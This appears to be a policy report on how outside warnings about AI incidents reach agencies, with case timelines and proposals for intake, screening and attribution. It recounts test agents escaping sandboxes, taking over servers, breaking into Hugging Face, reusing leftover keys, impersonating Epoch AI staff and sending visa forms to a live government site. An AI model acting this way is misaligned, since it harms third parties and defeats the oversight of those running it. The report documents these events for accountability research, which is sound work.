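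Large companies are also over-represented. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies told US investors. It links more incidents to OpenAI than to any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. That partly reflects how many people use these companies' products and how closely journalists follow the companies, so it does not show that their systems fail more often per user.

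Trends in incident counts are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that counts rise when the public pays more attention to AI, and that routine failures attract less coverage as people get used to them. A falling count could therefore mean that systems have become safer or that journalists are reporting fewer of their failures.

### Closed sharing groups

Companies often share security warnings in groups whose members promise confidentiality. Most of the AI groups are for companies, so they offer little to individual victims.

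| Group | Can deployers take part? | Can individual victims? |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Yes; anyone may submit, and MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership | They may submit, but membership is for organisations |
| CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Yes, its AI guide covers companies that adopt AI | It is not designed for them |
| Frontier Model Forum | Only if they develop frontier models | No |
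| Federal coordination group of July 2026 | Yes, if they provide essential services | No |
| Federal AI information-sharing centre | Undecided in February 2026 | Undecided in February 2026 |

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, started its incident-sharing scheme in 2024 as part of a programme supported by 16 member organisations, according to Sundar (2025). MITRE lists participants beyond AI developers, including the bank JPMorgan Chase and the telecoms company Verizon Business. Members receive anonymised data on incidents. The scheme concentrates on attacks against AI systems, so it would suit a bank whose chatbot has been hijacked better than a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool.

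CISA worked with companies and international partners through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to develop its January 2025 guide to AI-related incidents. Following the guide is voluntary.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement could solve much of the problem of A, B and C, provided that A uses it. They want the forum to publish how much members share, which would be an easy way to find out whether the agreement is being used. A deployer can ask its developer to pass a warning to the forum, but has no right to check whether the developer did so.

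The federal coordination group brings AI developers together with companies that provide essential services. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the group is meant to share information about software weaknesses that AI systems have found. A hospital could learn from it that its software needs fixing, but the group does not appear to collect reports of harm to patients.

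The information-sharing centre is the least certain of these. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, three federal bodies are to establish it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 an official at the cybersecurity agency said talks were continuing and he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). An organisation with the same name, AI-ISAC, had already opened in Florida. Its launch notice, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), places it at an association of information-sharing organisations and does not show that it is the federal centre. A company should check which of the two it is contacting before sending anything sensitive.

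### Why outsiders stay silent

Some people do not know where to report. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who study AI flaws were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, so members of the public are unlikely to find them.

Companies may fear lawsuits over reporting, just as developers do. Errol Weiss, security chief of the healthcare information-sharing group Health-ISAC, says that legal exposure keeps companies from discussing sensitive cyber incidents. An earlier federal council gave its participants some protection from liability, but its replacement does not, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, was close to expiry in mid-November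 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The White House's AI task force has discussed how infrastructure operators could report without fear of legal consequences, but THE Journal found no new rule.

Contracts can also prevent people from reporting. A bounty's non-disclosure agreement may do this explicitly, while a deployer's contract with its supplier may treat logs and test results as confidential. Reputation matters most to businesses that depend on trust. A clinic that reports a wrong dose reveals its own mistake as well as the software's, and usually gets nothing in return. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, lists hesitancy within organisations and a lack of incentives among the main obstacles. People who received only an automated reply to an earlier report also have little reason to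 report again.

Two surveys by security vendors measure how common AI incidents are, which gives an indirect idea of how many never become public. Proofpoint surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in January 2026. TechInformed reports that half of the organisations with AI security controls had experienced a suspected or confirmed AI incident. Smart Industry's *Survey* describes a Kiteworks survey in which almost two-thirds of the organisations that had deployed AI had experienced one.

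If these figures are roughly right, a public database with fewer than 2,000 cases contains only a tiny fraction of incidents. But both vendors sell protection against such incidents, Proofpoint included suspected incidents, and many of the events probably harmed nobody outside the company. The surveys support the view that a large share of incidents go unreported, but they don't show how many of those were serious.

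### What voluntary channels do better

Although several jurisdictions already required incident reports, most of what the public knows about recent incidents came from other sources. GovAI credits independent researchers, AI companies' own announcements, companies that agents had broken into, and government evaluators.

Voluntary channels also have a lower threshold. The overdose the pharmacist corrected is below the threshold for California's public portal, and she may have no duty to report it anywhere. She can still submit it to FLARE-AI, which accepts hazards, or to the AI Incident Database, which includes near harms.

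Voluntary reports can give early warning because the threshold for making them is low. An outsider can write to a developer within an hour, before anyone has established the cause or decided which law applies, while the EU's deadlines allow up to 15 days and start only when the responsible company knows enough. An early message helps little if nobody reads it, so in an emergency the outsider should telephone as well as write.

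People may be more candid when they are not making a legal statement. A bank that submits a case to MITRE can admit that its own staff gave an agent too much access, and other members can learn from the mistake without knowing which bank made it. But outsiders cannot check the account, and the bank can leave out whatever it likes.

Voluntary reports may matter most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot see how people use them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that these models and the agents built with them urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads between devices, and that the worm changed its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, the first reports would probably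 have to come from the owners of infected machines.

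## How long outside warnings took to reach agencies in 2026

Four intervals make up the time between the start of an AI incident and an agency's response:

*total delay = time to detect + time to attribute + time to notify + time until an agency acts*

The time to detect ends when an outside observer notices something is wrong, even if they take it for ordinary spam. The time to attribute ends when somebody establishes whose AI system caused the event. The time to notify ends when an agency able to act learns of it. The last interval ends when that agency does something that affects the company or warns other possible victims, such as sending formal questions, issuing an order or publishing an alert.

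Suppose a dosing tool starts suggesting wrong doses on a Monday. A pharmacist notices on Wednesday. The hospital already knows the vendor from its contract, so identifying it adds no delay. The hospital writes to the authority on Thursday, and a week later the authority tells other hospitals to stop using the tool. The total delay is 2 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 10 days.

Whether ten days is fast enough depends on the harm. A warning is in time if the agency acts before the harm ends by itself or spreads. If the vendor's routine update removes the fault after a week, the authority's message can no longer prevent anything. The message is also late if a second hospital gives a patient a wrong dose on the sixth day, because an earlier one could have protected that patient.

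The intervals do not always follow one another. A victim can call the police before anyone knows whose system was involved, in which case attribution does not add to the delay for the police. One incident can therefore have a different total delay for each agency. The time until the developer found out is also worth measuring, because the developer is often the only party that can switch the system off.

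### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case of 2026. OpenAI was running an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and use security flaws. The agents being tested were supposed to work without internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report.

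| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test; they decide that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's systems |
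| 13 July | The intrusion ends; Hugging Face has contained it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, having already told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | Agents take over further systems inside OpenAI, which sets off an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 20 or 21 July | OpenAI probably informs the AI Office |
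| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face took about two days to detect the intrusion of Saturday 11 July. It wrote on the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed detection. According to OpenAI, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single foothold to administrator-level control of several groups of servers, which is too fast for any agency to have responded, even with a good reporting form.

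Attribution took another seven days and needed evidence from both companies. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym. They also found that agents had been storing files in an account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems. It also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation.

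Hugging Face may therefore have had a strong clue before 20 July, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name. The public disclosure of 16 July listed no server names or accounts that a developer could have checked against its own records. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the company responsible, had thus been in contact for three days before either realised how the other was involved.

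Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion at most three days after detecting it, though the exact date is unknown. It did not wait for attribution before notifying anyone, and said in its disclosure that it did not know which model had powered the agents. The FBI declined to comment for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, an article in Fortune (Forlini, 2026).

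Herbosch notes that OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident, but neither side has published the date. It was most likely 20 or 21 July, because OpenAI could not have reported its own role before it found the link on 20 July, and it went public on 21 July. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". The official was talking about both companies at once and may have been speaking loosely, so the date remains a good guess.

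The agencies' responses are harder to date. No law enforcement agency seems to have described what it did with Hugging Face's report. The AI Office had no power to investigate or fine a model provider until 2 August (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). By 31 July it was in contact with OpenAI. That day, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026), but a general remark does not count as action here.

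The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is unclear whether any of them concerned the Hugging Face hack. By 9 October, the office had sent requests that did. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, lists the hack as one of the two subjects of those later requests.

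Counted from 11 July, the AI Office's total delay was between 44 and 90 days. The office knew about OpenAI's role within nine or ten days, but it had no powers to use until about twelve days after that.

Outsiders could not see any of this at the time. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complaining just before enforcement began that Europe's response had been "silence". By then the Commission had probably known about OpenAI's role for more than a week.

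### What happened after Hugging Face's warning

Hugging Face ended the harm to its own systems without help from an agency or OpenAI. Redwood Research, a non-profit that worked with METR to study the agents' behaviour, found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The traffic peaked on 11 July and fell sharply late on 13 July. No agency could therefore have acted in time to help Hugging Face.

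On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, agents in one OpenAI test run took control of the machine they were running on and moved on to connected systems. In a separate run, agents based on a different unreleased model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. They then changed OpenAI's cloud systems in a way that may have exposed a small part of those systems to the internet.

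OpenAI stresses that this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in and that the incident as a whole did not affect customer data. The first point is right, at least for 19 July, because the break-in had ended six days earlier. But the second run depended on leftovers from the earlier activity. If OpenAI had known on 17 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, it would probably have stopped the tests and started cleaning up, as it did within about a day of the alert on 19 July. Hugging Face's warning came early enough to prevent the new activity, but it lacked the details OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents.

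Stopping the agents took time even after 20 July. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of unreleased models involved, then found and shut down one more copy on 29 July. Forlini reports that the agents had used four accounts at four outside services, and that on 28 July, eight days after finding the link to Hugging Face, OpenAI was still promising to notify the owners of those services.

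OpenAI had better chances to prevent the intrusion than any outsider could have given it, because its first signals came before there was a victim to warn it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face. Staff correctly connected it with ExploitGym and knew that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but let the test continue. On 5 July they took the compromised server offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that the managers responsible for incidents did not know at the time the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

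Arnold and Llerena argue that state laws such as California's may not have required a report to an agency at all. They think fairly relaxed deadlines are acceptable for many incidents of this kind, so that the company can concentrate on limiting the damage and send a short notice first if officials need one. The events of 20 July support their view, since OpenAI did not need an agency to tell it to stop the test. But a faster report might have helped in the week before, because an agency that knew about the break-in could have asked the large developers to check their records for the accounts and server names that Hugging Face had found. Hugging Face could have asked them too, but it would have had to share sensitive evidence with several companies, one of which might have been responsible.

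### Where Reuters and OpenAI differ

In late July the news agency Reuters published an account of the intrusion based on people familiar with the investigation. Paganini (2026) summarised it on the website Security Affairs. It differs from OpenAI's later report on several points:

| Question | Reuters, as summarised by Paganini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI find evidence of its role? | Staff found it in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July | An alert on 19 July did not point to Hugging Face; evidence of the link emerged on 20 July |
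| When did the companies first speak? | On or around 20 July | On 17 July, when OpenAI asked as a customer whether the break-in affected its data |
| How long did OpenAI miss the problem? | At least a week after the model first showed troubling behaviour | Its systems raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but it found the link only on 20 July |

The first two differences are small and may not be real contradictions. Some employees could have seen suspicious log entries on the Saturday, before the company drew any conclusion. A customer's question about its own data is arguably not a conversation about who carried out the attack. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

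OpenAI's dates are probably better to use, because they come from its own logs and outside advisers checked the key findings. OpenAI had an interest in appearing alert, but its report is less flattering than the news story on the last question. By OpenAI's account, 23 days passed between the first security alert connected with the test and the discovery of that connection.

More importantly, the accounts differ on what part Hugging Face's warning played. Reuters's sources said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its post, and Paganini describes OpenAI's staff as reading the post to learn what their own model had done. In OpenAI's version, the investigation started with an alert about its own systems and the stolen credentials led its staff to Hugging Face, so they would probably have contacted Hugging Face even if it had published nothing.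 Both versions agree that the post came first, so the dates do not show how much it helped. The FBI's role is equally unclear, since neither account says that it passed a warning to OpenAI.

### Agents on Epoch AI's website

A smaller case involved agents run by a company that was neither the victim nor, apparently, the developer of the models. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI systems, gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents searched for the answers, which did not exist, on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. They probed the site for weaknesses and posed as named members of Epoch's staff.

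Epoch noticed the agents on its site. Trajectory, the company responsible, first tried redirecting them to a local copy, but the agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real website twice.

Both organisations published reports on 13 November, 13 to 43 days after the events, depending on when in October they happened. Neely does not mention any report to an agency, and writes that no regulator had the mandate to ask for one. That is roughly true under the laws on AI incidents. Epoch could still have reported the attempted break-in to the FBI or CISA, but since nobody was harmed, it is hard to see what either agency would have done.

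Neely argues that each organisation was open because it knew that the other would publish. This is plausible. Trajectory's report was unusually frank and described a gap in supervision that arose when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed in its report that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. However, both organisations make their living from careful measurement and had much to lose by hiding a mistake, as Neely partly concedes. A company that runs agents to send marketing emails would have less reason to be candid, and the owner of a small website may lack the skills to notice the agents or enough readers to embarrass anyone.

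### Grok's sexualised images

Images altered by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could be attributed immediately because Grok published them under its own name. In the last week of December 2025, the social network X, which belonged to xAI, made it easy for users to have Grok alter any picture on the site. Users told it to undress women in ordinary photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok often posted the result as a public reply, where the woman and her acquaintances could see it. Some of the images showed children.

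The victims were often the first to notice. Many complained publicly on X or to journalists, and the authorities followed within days:

- On 2 January 2026 India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to explain what it had done about the images, and French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors in Paris.
- On 5 January Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself.
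- On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok.
- On 10 and 11 January Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok.
- On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January California's Attorney General opened one too.
- On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying users to generate images in replies. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Journalists found that Grok's separate app still did so.

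The total delay, counted to the first formal demands, was thus about a week. This was by far the shortest delay of the cases here, but the authorities still acted too late. Using a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Even if the true number was much lower, the images had spread long before the first country blocked Grok, and nobody can recall the copies that people saved.

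The starting date is also debatable. In August 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate a "spicy" setting in Grok's image generator that produced sexual content. The delay was more than four months if counted from that warning.

The authorities could take their first steps quickly because they did not need an incident report from xAI, any other information that only xAI had, or a law about AI incidents. Anyone could see the images, the victims could identify themselves, and existing laws on platforms and sexual images applied. A woman whose picture someone altered with a privately run open-weight model would have had a much harder time, because neither she nor the police could easily have found out which model was used.

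### Visa applications on a live government website

By contrast, the outside observer had almost nothing to notice when an Anthropic model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The incident was public by 10 October, when Willison quoted a New York Times article about it.

The model submitted the first application 132 to 162 days before that date, depending on the day in May. Anthropic may have told the State Department earlier, but the public accounts do not give a date.

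A better reporting channel for outsiders would probably have made no difference. The State Department receives millions of applications a year, and nobody would have recognized twenty more incomplete ones as an AI incident.

The important delay was therefore Anthropic's own. The model kept submitting applications for months. Anthropic's monitoring probably missed them, though it may have detected them without leading anyone to stop them. No reporting system could have stopped the first application, but a control that prevents test agents from sending anything to real websites would have stopped it.

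### The delays compared

The earlier RubyGems flood took four months to attribute. A week after the attribution, Euractiv reported that the AI Office knew about the incident, although OpenAI had filed no formal report. In another earlier case, a moderator at the German programming wiki DSEWiki noticed what looked like spam nine days after the agents arrived, and outside researchers published their account on 4 September.

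The Commission had OpenAI's report on the wiki by 7 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), but The Next Web notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report. If OpenAI filed the report before 4 September, it had recognised its own agents before the researchers went public, and attribution took less time than the table shows.

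| Case | Start | Detect | Attribute | Notify an agency | Agency acts | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 2 days | 7 days | Law enforcement: at most 3 days after detection. AI Office: 0 or 1 day after attribution | Law enforcement: unknown. AI Office: 34 to 81 days | No; Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself, and agents took over more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July |
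| RubyGems | 11 May | 1 day | 122 days | At most 7 days | Contact with OpenAI; no formal step announced | No; agents returned in May and June |
| German wiki | 24 May | 9 days, as spam | At most 94 days | At most 3 days after attribution | Commission said on 7 September that it was looking into the case | No; the agents had stopped by early July |
| Epoch AI | October | Day unknown | At most 43 days, including detection | No report known | No action known | Not applicable; nobody came to harm |
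| Grok | Late December 2025 | Almost at once | None needed | A few days, mostly through the press | First formal demands about a week after the start | No; the images had already spread |
| Visa forms | May | By the developer, day unknown | None needed | At most 162 days, including detection | No action known | Hardly applicable; the department processed none of the forms |

The RubyGems interval starts on 11 May, with the mass submission of packages. Starting it on 5 May, when an agent uploaded a first package, would make the time to detection a week instead of a day. The interval for the Hugging Face intrusion also depends on the start date. Forlini dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents were preparing it with the help of other services, which makes the time to detection four days. The choice of start date changes the shortest intervals a lot and the longest ones hardly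 at all.

In the three cases where OpenAI's agents appeared unannounced on somebody else's site, most of the delay before an agency knew came from working out whose agents they were. This took seven of nine days at Hugging Face, up to 94 of 103 at the wiki, and 122 of 123 at RubyGems. A shorter legal deadline for notifying the authorities would have saved at most a few days in each case, because the deadline normally starts when the developer knows its system was involved.

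Hugging Face was much faster than the other two, for reasons that are unlikely to recur often. It is a technology company with specialists on call, the attackers left an OpenAI server name in its records, and OpenAI was investigating its own systems that same week. The wiki had one active moderator, who had no particular reason to look for an AI developer behind the spam.

### What six well-known cases can show

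An average of these delays would mean very little, because the table includes only cases that somebody eventually worked out and made public. It leaves out incidents that nobody has attributed, which have the longest delays. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found activity by OpenAI's agents on its own sites only when it went looking after the wiki case, according to a statement that Willison quotes. Other website operators may have similar traces in their logs and no reason to check.

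Some quick cases are probably missing too. When an agent overloads a small company's website and the operator apologises the same afternoon, neither side has much reason to write about it. Publicity can also shorten the last interval, because an agency may act faster for a famous victim or after many complaints than it would for one rejected job applicant. These distortions work in different directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

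The six cases are not independent. Three involve OpenAI's agents between May and July, and in all three the agents were looking for information or solutions outside the places where OpenAI meant them to work. The cases provide a good deal of evidence about OpenAI's testing and training in those months, but much less about hospital chatbots or hiring tools, where harm develops more slowly and the product usually has a known vendor.

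Laws that count reporting deadlines from when the developer discovers an incident make most sense if developers usually find out first. This sample is small, but a small sample can still disprove a general claim. At Hugging Face, the wiki and RubyGems, outsiders noticed the effects before OpenAI publicly connected them with its agents, and for Hugging Face the later date comes from OpenAI itself. The visa forms case shows that outsiders cannot be the only safeguard, and in the Grok case an agency responded within days but was still too late.

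The table cannot show whether a legal duty to report makes warnings arrive faster, because there is no comparable group of incidents from before and after such a duty took effect. It also cannot show how common these events are.

Estimating how common these incidents are requires examining a complete set of cases, not just the striking ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this with 122 of its own test runs and found that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test in 10 of them, or about 8%. The agents took 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. The 8% is a share of all 122 runs, including those in which nothing went wrong, but it applies to demanding tests of very capable models and not to ordinary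 use.

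## How an agency can receive and act on outside reports

An outside report can prevent harm only if an agency reads it, identifies whose AI system caused the event, and gets it to an official who can act. Many governments have not settled who must report what. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom among others, has 105 findings on serious incident reporting, 78 of which are that no rule exists. Most of the other 27 name a body to report to but omit what triggers a report, when it is due, or both.

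An agency that wants to use outside reports has five steps to get right:

| Step | Choice | Sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | One form for all AI incidents, or one for each agency | People abandon the form, or their reports lack the product and the time |
| Screening | How many false alarms to accept for each serious case found | The press reveals serious cases that the agency already had on file |
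| Attribution request | Ask one developer or several; ask politely or use legal powers | Developers mostly answer that they cannot tell, or someone later traces an event to a developer that said no |
| Hand-over | Keep the case, or pass it to a body with power over the product | Cases move between agencies and no named official accepts them |
| Reply | Confirm receipt only, or also tell the sender the outcome | People who reported once do not report again |

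### Intake

The form should ask for facts that the sender is likely to have. California asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a legal question that few victims can answer. The channel that New York's RAISE Act will open to developers and the public asks for the same four items as California's, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A better form would ask what happened and when, which product the sender was dealing with, who was harmed, whether the danger continues, and what evidence the sender has kept. It would accept "unknown" for any answer.

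With a single form for all AI incidents, the sender doesn't have to guess which agency is responsible. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that many separate processes would make people tired of reporting. But a single form attracts complaints that belong elsewhere, so the agency needs staff who can redirect them. Deployers and hosting companies should be able to register in advance, so that the agency knows who they are and has a secure way to receive their logs.

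Anonymous reports protect the sender, but the agency cannot ask the sender for a missing log. Confidential reports are usually a better compromise. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Its analysts can call the sender to clear up details before they remove the sender's name from the report.

Pilots are probably more candid with NASA because it can't punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine safety-critical industries, discusses how reporting systems differ depending on whether a regulator or another agency runs them. For AI, who runs the system matters most to deployers, because a hospital that reports a wrong dose may also be reporting its own mistake. A rejected job applicant doesn't have that worry and would rather write directly to someone with power over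 the employer.

### Screening

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports from the public in a year, and 1% of them are truly serious. A quick first screen passes 90% of the serious reports to an expert, but also wrongly passes 5% of the rest:

- serious reports passed: 90% of 100 = 90
- other reports passed: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- total passed: 585, of which about 15% are serious

The screen wrongly flags only one in twenty ordinary reports, but ordinary reports outnumber serious ones by 99 to 1, so roughly 85 of every 100 reports that reach an expert are false alarms. The screen also misses 10 serious cases.

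The agency could lower its screening threshold. If the screen passed 98% of the serious reports and 20% of the others, it would find eight additional serious cases, but experts would have to read 2,078 reports instead of 585. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm could follow from a missed case. It probably is worthwhile for deaths and continuing danger, so the agency could apply the lower threshold only to reports that mention a death or continuing danger.

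It also helps to know who sent a report. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 reports come from identified deployers and hosts, whose staff have checked their logs, and that 60 of the 100 serious cases are among them. The same screen then gives this result:

| Sender | Reports | Serious | Passed to an expert | Serious among those passed | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified deployers and hosts | 1,000 | 60 | 101 | 54 (53%) | 6 |
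| Everyone else | 9,000 | 40 | 484 | 36 (7%) | 4 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 585 | 90 (15%) | 10 |

The totals are the same as before, but an expert who starts with the organisations' reports finds 54 serious cases in the first 101. The agency could also skip the first screen for organisations and have experts read all 1,000 of their reports. It would then miss only 4 serious cases, but experts would read 1,484 reports in all. At two hours each, that is about 3,000 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs.

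These numbers are invented, and the benefit disappears if organisations' reports are no better than the public's. The agency also must not neglect the queue of public reports, which may be the only ones about a biased employer or a careless clinic, because organisations have little reason to report harm they would be blamed for.

A surge of weak reports would do more damage than a slightly worse screen. If the total rose to 100,000 with no additional serious cases, the same screen would pass 5,085 reports, and fewer than 2% of them would be serious. Chatbots make this more likely because anyone can now use one to produce a plausible report in seconds. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many poor reports written by AI. An agency shouldn't reject reports just because AI wrote them, since a victim may use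 AI for help with the language. It can ask for details that are hard to invent, such as a request identifier that the developer can check.

Reading reports one at a time will also miss harms that look trivial in each single case. Agencies that monitor medicines deal with this by comparing proportions. Their proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is:

*PRR = (share of reports about this product that mention the problem) ÷ (share of reports about all other products that mention it)*

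Suppose that 30 of 200 reports about one hiring tool mention age, compared with 120 of 4,000 reports about all other hiring tools. That is 15% against 3%, a ratio of 5. A common rule of thumb is to look into any ratio of at least 2 that rests on at least three cases and passes a statistical test for chance. A great advantage of this method is that the agency does not need to know how many people use the tool. But a single news story about age bias in that tool could also push the ratio up, so a high ratio justifies little more than an investigation.

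### Asking developers whose system it was

When a report does not identify the system, an agency can ask all the large developers at once to search their logs, without naming the victim. It should do this only for serious cases with an unknown source, because having ten developers search for every serious report would mean about 900 searches a year in the example above.

In its request, the agency should tell developers to preserve any matching logs immediately. Cloud services delete many of their logs after 30 days, while the wiki and RubyGems cases took about three and four months, respectively, to attribute. If a customer's agents had been responsible, the prompts could well have been deleted by then.

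Developers may have reasons not to search very hard. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which concerns national security threats, would require notice of an incident within 24 hours and give an agency powers to obtain information and coordinate containment. Such powers need limits. For example, a developer could confirm that the activity came from its systems and keep the records, but name the customer only if the agency has a legal basis to demand the name.

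Even a developer that searches honestly may fail to find its own agents, so the agency needs to know how far it can trust a denial. It could test this by running a few harmless agents on each developer's models, then asking the developers to identify the agents from the traces left on a website. If a developer finds only half of them, its denial is weak evidence that an agent wasn't running on its models.

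### Handing the case to someone who can act

The office that receives a report may have no power over the product. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that neither law specifies what the recipient should do with the report. The laws also don't ensure that the recipient has the knowledge, staff or legal authority to intervene.

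Perez also examined how often anything stops a harmful AI system, using 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%. In 632 of those 972, a stop would have been possible but the means were missing, and in 506 of the 632, the missing means were legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and autonomous agents, the missing means were usually technical.

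These figures are rough because two language models did most of the classification, and a coding rule counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raised the legal share considerably. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it probably contains too few cases that someone stopped in time. Still, the study suggests that for many harms an intake office would struggle to find anyone with the authority to stop the system.

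Existing regulators can handle some of these reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sharing reports with agencies that have authority and expertise in the relevant field, so a report of a wrong dose would go to the medical regulator and a report of a biased hiring tool to a civil rights agency. The intake office should keep a case open until a named official at the receiving agency accepts it. Otherwise, each office may assume the other is working on it.

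Urgent cases need a separate route. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the leading developers' industry body, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing, because they serve different purposes. If an AI agent is breaking into servers, the report should go to a duty officer who has telephone numbers for the developers and the cloud companies. A database that officials analyse once a year is suitable for statistics but too slow for such a case.

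### Replying to the sender

An automatic reply with a case number costs almost nothing and gives the sender proof of the date. For the 585 reports that pass the screen, the agency could also send a short message when it closes the case, passes it on or opens an investigation, and can leave out trade secrets and personal data. A sender who learns that another agency has the case can send new evidence there.

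Outsiders also need a way to judge the system as a whole. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly by whether they have published records of how they handled specific AI incidents since 2024, and whether incidents in public databases have received an official response. Putting a form on a website is not enough to meet those criteria. An agency could also publish quarterly figures on how many reports it received, read and passed on, and the median number of days each step took. These figures would not identify any victim or company.

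### What outside reports have achieved in other fields

Since the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, US hospitals and nursing homes have had to report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. Congress had good reason to require this, because its audit office had found in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA.

The duty has helped less than Congress probably hoped. Manufacturers still send well over 90% of device reports. In 2016, after inspecting 17 hospitals, the FDA said that some had failed to file required reports or lacked adequate procedures for filing them. It said it did not believe these hospitals were unusual. In 2009, the health department's inspector general had criticised the FDA for not consistently reading reports promptly and for rarely acting when reports came late.

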